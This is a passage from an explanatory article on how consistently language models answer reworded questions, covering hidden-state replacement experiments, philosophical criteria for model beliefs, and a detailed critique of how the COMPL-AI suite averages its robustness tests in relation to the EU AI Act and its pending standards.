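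They also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the approximation. They replaced the hidden state that one prompt produced at a certain layer with the state from another prompt with the same meaning, then let the model continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log-probabilities of the correct answer originally differed by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability.

| Layer of the replacement | Remaining difference | As a factor |
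|---|---|---|
| no replacement | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| a quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| three quarters | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The same pattern appeared in all eleven models, but part of it should be expected in any model. Replacing the state just before the output would make the two results identical, so later replacements should be expected to work better. The experiment shows that the effect of wording passes through these states. Liu and Chu's claim that distance causes the sensitivity remains unproven, because the size of the distance may not matter more than its direction.

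They also found that in nine of the eleven models, the template explained considerably more of the variation in raw scores than the question did. But a template can have a large effect on raw scores without changing any answers. If it adds 5 to the raw score of every option, for example, the probabilities stay the same.

### Consistent for the wrong reasons

Consistent answers don't prove that a model reasons soundly, just as inconsistent ones don't prove that it lacks a settled view. A model can answer consistently across many rewordings because it memorised the answer, always says "yes", or follows a crude rule. New questions and contrast edits catch the first two fairly easily, but a crude rule can be much harder to detect.

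A program that compares countries by population could always pick the more famous one. It would give the same answer in every wording and in either order, and when asked for the *less* populous country, it would correctly switch to the other name. Its answers would also be transitive: if it ranked France above Spain and Spain above Portugal, it would rank France above Portugal. The program would pass all these checks, yet in the data from Lehmann and colleagues, the more famous country was the more populous one in only 68% of pairs. For chemical elements and their atomic numbers, the same rule would be right only 24% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the best known.

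Checking some of the answers against known facts would expose this program, but it might not expose a model whose rule matches the truth on every question with a known answer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of tracking what most Westerners believe instead of what is true. The two nearly always match on settled facts, but popular opinion is sometimes wrong, including on some questions whose answers nobody can yet check.

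### When a model counts as having beliefs

A "settled view" is close to what philosophers call a belief. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal signal that marks statements as true or false, and they propose four conditions for saying that a language model has a belief. A model can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | A possible test |
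|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal is mostly right where the model should know the facts | Well-established facts |
| Coherence | Rewording a statement doesn't change the signal, and negating it reverses the signal | Paraphrases, negations and combined statements |
| Uniformity | The same signal works in every subject | Find it with statements about cities, then try it on numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the signal when it answers | Alter the signal and see whether the answers get worse |

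Consistency across rewordings is thus only part of one condition. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence, since people don't have it either. On their account, a few changed answers make it somewhat less useful to speak of a model's beliefs but don't rule out that it has them. They also think coherence alone isn't enough, as the example of Western opinion illustrates.

Researchers look for an internal signal of truth with a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's hidden states and predicts whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built probes that predicted this accurately for statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Either the model had no coherent signal or the probe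 had picked up something else that happened to match the truth in the original statements. Tests that use a model's answers have the same ambiguity, because an inconsistent result may come from the measurement rather than the model.

Evidence on uniformity is mixed. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the signal can differ even between positive and negated statements about the same subject. Marks and Tegmark also altered the signal to see whether a model's true-or-false judgements would get worse, which is the most direct kind of test for use. Lehmann and colleagues' results suggest that small models often fail on use, since they can output numbers that they then don't use. This evidence is indirect because the study didn't examine the models' hidden states.

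Hofweber and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether it makes sense to hold a model to standards of consistency at all. They call a system *irrational* if it falls short of standards that apply to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and *arational* if the standards don't apply to it, as with a toaster.

On this view, whether a state is a belief depends on what it is supposed to achieve. A false belief is defective just because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining you are a chef when you aren't. Developers train a base model only to predict text, so a false internal picture of the world that predicts text well does everything it is supposed to do, and therefore isn't a belief. Training on human feedback can change this because people can reward true answers, which makes truth part of what the model's states are supposed to achieve.

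If that is right, the same pair of contradictory answers is a failure of rationality in a suitably trained chat model but not in the base model. Herrmann and Levinstein reject inferring how a system works from what it was trained for. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans still came to track the truth in some domains because it was useful.

The distinction between base and chat models is also less clear than Hofweber and colleagues suggest. Raters can only reward answers that seem true to them, so by the same reasoning a chat model's states would aim at convincing its raters, which isn't the same as being right. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions are more helpful for predicting what a model will do, since they can be tested without settling what the model's states are for.

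### What a violation proves

As with the monotonicity checks, if a model's answers break a valid rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the inconsistency alone doesn't show which. The same is true of two different answers to a question with one correct answer. This conclusion depends only on the rule being valid and the answers being read correctly, not on a theory of belief.

Any stronger claim needs evidence beyond the two answers.

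| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The wording caused the change | Repeated runs of each prompt |
| The model was confident both times | The probability of each option in both wordings |
| The model doesn't know the fact | Failure in other formats too, including open questions and written reasoning |
| The model knows the fact but didn't use it | Success in another format, and an experiment in which altering the stored information changes the answer |
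| The model has no coherent view of a subject | Frequent, confident contradictions across many questions on it |
| The model reasons badly in general | The same across many subjects and rules, along with poor results on the task itself |

The last row also requires poor results because a few contradictions, even glaring ones, don't show that a system is bad at its task. Fluri and colleagues checked whether the chess engine Leela Chess Zero rated a position about the same after playing the move it considered best. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after its own recommended move. The rating changed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, in about 120 of 400,000 positions (0.03%). Each of these is a real error, and some could lose a game, but the engine still plays better than any human.

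## Averaging the scores: COMPL-AI and the EU AI Act

COMPL-AI, the source of many of the scores in earlier sections, is an attempt to turn the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act into tests developers can run. Its "Robustness and Predictability" score averages the MMLU rewording test, two contrast sets, the monotonicity checks and a fifth test called self-check consistency.

ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Zurich company LatticeFlow AI released the suite on 16 October 2024. According to INSAIT's launch statement (2024), it includes 27 benchmarks. The suite has no legal standing. Guldimann and colleagues write that it isn't official auditing software, and they set no pass mark because no official standard defines one yet.

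### From Article 15 to five tests

Guldimann and colleagues got from the law to a score in four steps:

1. They took six ethical principles from Recital 27, which is part of the Act's introduction and not binding. One of them is technical robustness and safety.
2. They looked for articles that bear on each principle and restated them as technical requirements. "Robustness and Predictability" comes from Article 15, on high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55, on the most capable general-purpose models.
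3. They chose published tests for each requirement that they could measure.
4. They put every test on a scale from 0 to 1 and took plain averages, first over the tests of a requirement, then over the requirements of a principle, then over the principles.

The COMPL-AI paper's quotations mostly match the final text of the Act, but it gives one wrong paragraph number. The rule that systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" is in Article 15(4), not 15(3). Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) makes the same mistake.

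The omitted words matter more. Article 15(1) also requires that systems "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Article 15(4) mentions errors that arise "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems", which is the Act's best support for testing rewordings, since people who interact with a system phrase things in many ways.

Even so, the Act doesn't explicitly require a model to give the same answer to two wordings of a question. "Consistently" in paragraph 1 refers to maintaining a level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over time. The word "predictability" doesn't appear in Article 15. Contradictory forecasts might count as "inconsistencies" under paragraph 4, but that is an interpretation. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the article contains no metrics or thresholds, and that paragraph 2 leaves the development of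 benchmarks for later.

Article 15 also applies to whole systems, whereas COMPL-AI tests a model by itself. Under paragraph 4, a provider may achieve robustness through backup or redundancy. For example, a company could ask the model each customer's question in three wordings and pass the case to an employee if the answers differ. This would make the system safer without changing the model's COMPL-AI score.

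### Self-check consistency

In the fifth test, the model writes a description of a topic. The evaluators break each sentence into a subject, an object and a predicate, and the model writes a new sentence from these parts. ChatGPT then judges whether the two sentences contradict each other.

The score is presumably the share of sentence pairs without a contradiction, because Guldimann and colleagues state that higher is better on every test. They describe it as the percentage of contradictions, but that would make GPT-4 Turbo, at 0.87, the worst of the twelve models. Llama 2-7B has the lowest score, 0.67, so a third of its pairs presumably contained a contradiction.

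That is surprisingly many. If the original sentence is "Ada Lovelace was born in London" and the model receives "Ada Lovelace", "London" and "was born in", it can hardly write anything that contradicts the original. The actual test may instead leave the object blank for the model to fill in, which would check whether the model states the same fact twice.

Either way, a model can do well by being vague, since "Ada Lovelace was an important figure" is hard to contradict. A model can also pass by repeating the same false statement. And because ChatGPT is the judge, some of the contradictions it reports may be its own mistakes.

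### Which tests decide the average

The requirement score is the mean of the five tests:

$$R = \frac{x_{\text{MMLU}} + x_{\text{BoolQ}} + x_{\text{IMDB}} + x_{\text{monotonicity}} + x_{\text{self-check}}}{5}$$

Each test has a weight of one fifth, but a test on which all models score nearly the same can't do much to separate them. The next table covers the eleven models with scores on all five tests. The third column is the gap between the highest and lowest score divided by five. The fourth shows how much of the variance of $R$ each test accounts for, calculated as

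$$\frac{\text{Cov}(x_k, R)}{5\,\text{Var}(R)}$$

| Test | Lowest and highest score | Largest effect on the average | Share of the variance | Score for random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with rewordings | 0.94, 1.00 | 0.012 | 2% | about 1.00 |
| BoolQ contrast set | 0.25, 0.867 | 0.123 | 40% | 0.5 |
| IMDB contrast set | 0.12, 0.985 | 0.173 | 37% | 0.5 |
| Monotonicity checks | 0.57, 0.78 | 0.042 | 12% | 0.5 |
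| Self-check consistency | 0.67, 0.87 | 0.040 | 10% | no fixed level |

The two contrast sets, where the edit changes the correct answer, account for about three quarters of the differences between models, while the only test that rewords a question without changing its meaning accounts for 2%. Recalculating the average without one kind of test or the other leads to the same conclusion.

| Model | All five tests (published) | Without the MMLU test | Without the contrast sets |
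|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Yi-34B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

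Leaving out the MMLU test doesn't change the models' ranking. Without the contrast sets, the gap between the best and worst model shrinks from 0.37 to 0.14, and Mistral-7B is no longer last.

This affects one of the main findings of Guldimann and colleagues, that small models are not robust. They point to Llama 2-7B, Llama 2-13B and Mistral-7B, which have the three lowest averages. But Mistral-7B kept 98% of its accuracy when the questions were reworded, while Llama 2-70B, a model ten times its size, kept 95%. Mistral-7B has the lowest average because of its score on the contrast sets, where it may have copied the answer shown in the prompt.

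Rescaling every column so that the lowest model gets 0 and the highest gets 1 would give the MMLU test as much influence on the average as the other tests. But the new ranking would depend partly on noise, because the MMLU scores span only 0.06, hardly more than their margin of error.

### Guessing, crude rules and missing tests

The five scales also have different baselines. A model that guesses at random gets about 1.00 on the MMLU test and about 0.5 on each of the next three, so it averages at least 0.50 even if it contradicts itself in every sentence of the self-check test. With Llama 2-7B's self-check score of 0.67, it would average 0.63 and rank above three of the models in the table.

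A program with a few crude rules could do much better. Suppose it answers "A" to every MMLU question, reverses whatever answer the contrast-set prompts show, makes random forecasts, and writes the same vague sentence about every topic. Assuming the IMDB prompt shows the first label, as the BoolQ prompt does, the program would score 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.50 and 1.00. The average is 0.90, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4 Turbo doesn't work this way, but the average alone doesn't distinguish the two.

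Another problem is that the averages don't all cover the same tests. Guldimann and colleagues couldn't run every test on every model, partly because of restrictions in the commercial interfaces, and they left missing results out of the average. Claude 3 Opus has scores on only two of the five tests, 0.78 for monotonicity and 0.85 for self-check. Its average of 0.81, which is marked as incomplete, puts it in second place.

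On those two tests alone, Claude 3 Opus ranks second, just behind GPT-4 Turbo. But its 0.81 isn't comparable with the other models' averages, which include more tests. Averaged over the same two tests, GPT-4 Turbo would drop from 0.90 to 0.83 and Mistral-7B would rise from 0.53 to 0.64. If Claude's missing scores fell within the range of the other models' scores, its full average could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.90.

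### From one requirement to an overall score

Guldimann and colleagues justify plain averages by noting that the Act doesn't rank its requirements. However, averaging in several stages gives the tests very different weights. The robustness score is one of two under its principle (the other is resistance to cyberattacks), and that principle is one of five with scores. Each robustness test therefore counts for

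$$\frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{1}{50}$$

of the overall score. A test of toxic text completions counts for 1/10, because it is one of only two scored tests under its principle. The whole gap between the best and worst model on the MMLU rewording test changes the overall score by about 0.001, which disappears when the scores are rounded to two decimals.

The choice of stages matters too. GPT-4 Turbo's overall score is 0.84 as an average over principles and 0.81 as an average over requirements, and both figures appear in the same paper. The Batch, an AI newsletter, found a third figure, 0.89, in the published reports on individual models and noted the mismatch in *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*

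### What readers make of the score

That article, which wrongly describes the BoolQ contrast set as a rewording test, also states that the Act requires consistent responses despite minor variations in the prompt. That requirement is COMPL-AI's interpretation and does not appear in the text of the Act.

The same article describes monotonicity as a measure of how well a model "maintains its internal logic across prompts". The paper defines it much more narrowly, as the rank correlation between five dates and a model's five forecasts. The article also says the category examines whether a model can find and correct its own errors, but none of the tests does this. The closest is self-check consistency, in which ChatGPT, rather than the model being tested, looks for the contradictions, and the model is not asked to fix them.

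BNP Paribas already uses COMPL-AI's categories. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for staff at the bank who approve language models but don't run the tests themselves. The dashboard covers COMPL-AI's 18 requirements, 12 of which current benchmarks can measure. In a study of ten people, mostly research staff, participants took an average of 30 seconds to find a fact on the dashboard and 56 seconds in the raw files.

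The dashboard sorts scores into bands divided at 0.40 and 0.70, and it combines four requirements into a "Trust Factor", with robustness weighted 0.20 and cyber resilience 0.35. Quériaux and colleagues state that these numbers are policy choices and that the Trust Factor is meant to guide navigation rather than give a verdict. They also found that a single score per requirement hides how many tests it is based on. Letting reviewers open a score to see its tests should help.

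Under their limits, Llama 2-70B's 2024 robustness score of 0.71 would put it in the top band, and Llama 3-8B's 0.69 would put it in the middle one. If the BoolQ test had 60 questions, as the scores suggest, five more wrong answers would move Llama 2-70B down a band, and three more right answers would lift Llama 3-8B to the limit between the two bands. A model that guesses couldn't fall into the lowest band, because its average would be at least 0.50.

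### Standards and deadlines in late 2026

COMPL-AI's developers, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, say the new version will also cover the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. They want benchmarks that remain difficult for frontier models. The update was still in progress in their repository as of March 2026. The robustness category still has five tests of the same kinds as before.

LatticeFlow AI has also published results for DeepSeek's models, which did well on toxicity but ranked below average on bias. The 2024 component scores are not a reliable guide to how current models would rank.

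The official measures will come from European standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard for one of the Act's requirements is presumed to meet that requirement, so these standards will matter far more than an unofficial benchmark. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to finish the standards faster.

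The standard on robustness isn't ready. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the Serbian standards institute ISS, lists a combined draft on accuracy and robustness, numbered 18229-2, as finishing its committee stage in May 2026. The German institute DIN's listing, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, dates the draft January 2027. DIN also lists a separate part on robustness and a related project on accuracy, both started on 4 August 2026, so the committee appears to be splitting the combined standard in two. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, already lists the standard on quality management as published.

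Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that problems with standards contributed to the later deadlines for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the duties for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates. The duties in Article 55 follow a separate timetable and have applied since August 2025.

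It is uncertain whether the new standard will specify which rewordings to test or how much accuracy a system may lose. Tamponi and colleagues expect the planned standards to stay generic, and argue that no single robustness test could suit every use. An evaluator has to decide what should stay stable under which disturbances. For a bank's chatbot, customers' typos and dialects matter far more than the order of its forecasts about Mount Everest. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared terms, more specific standards for each field, and a shared collection of tests that providers can add to.

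### Whether the suite is useful

The strongest argument for COMPL-AI is that its tests are specific enough to dispute. "An appropriate level of robustness" is hard to dispute or check, but anyone can examine a test of 500 MMLU questions with ten listed changes. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, welcomed the suite at its launch as a "first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements". Readers can find out what drives the average only because Guldimann and colleagues also published the score for every test.

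COMPL-AI's choice of tests is better than its way of combining them. A regulator needs separate results for rewordings and contrast sets, because an average lets a good score on one make up for a failure on the other.

Critics object that benchmarks like these may not measure what the law is about. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) describes a fundamental disconnect between common benchmarks and the Act, and cites research in which general capability explained many high scores on safety benchmarks. Similarly, COMPL-AI's robustness score has a correlation of 0.84 with plain MMLU accuracy across the eleven models with complete results. Some correlation is reasonable, since a model that reads better should do better on contrast sets. But a company could have ranked the models by MMLU accuracy and gotten much the same order without testing robustness.

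Guldimann and colleagues intended the suite for developers who want to find weaknesses in their own models, and individual results can help them do that. A BoolQ score of 0.28, for instance, is a good reason to look at the model's replies to those questions. An average of 0.53 does not point developers to anything so specific, and regulators have no official threshold to judge it against.
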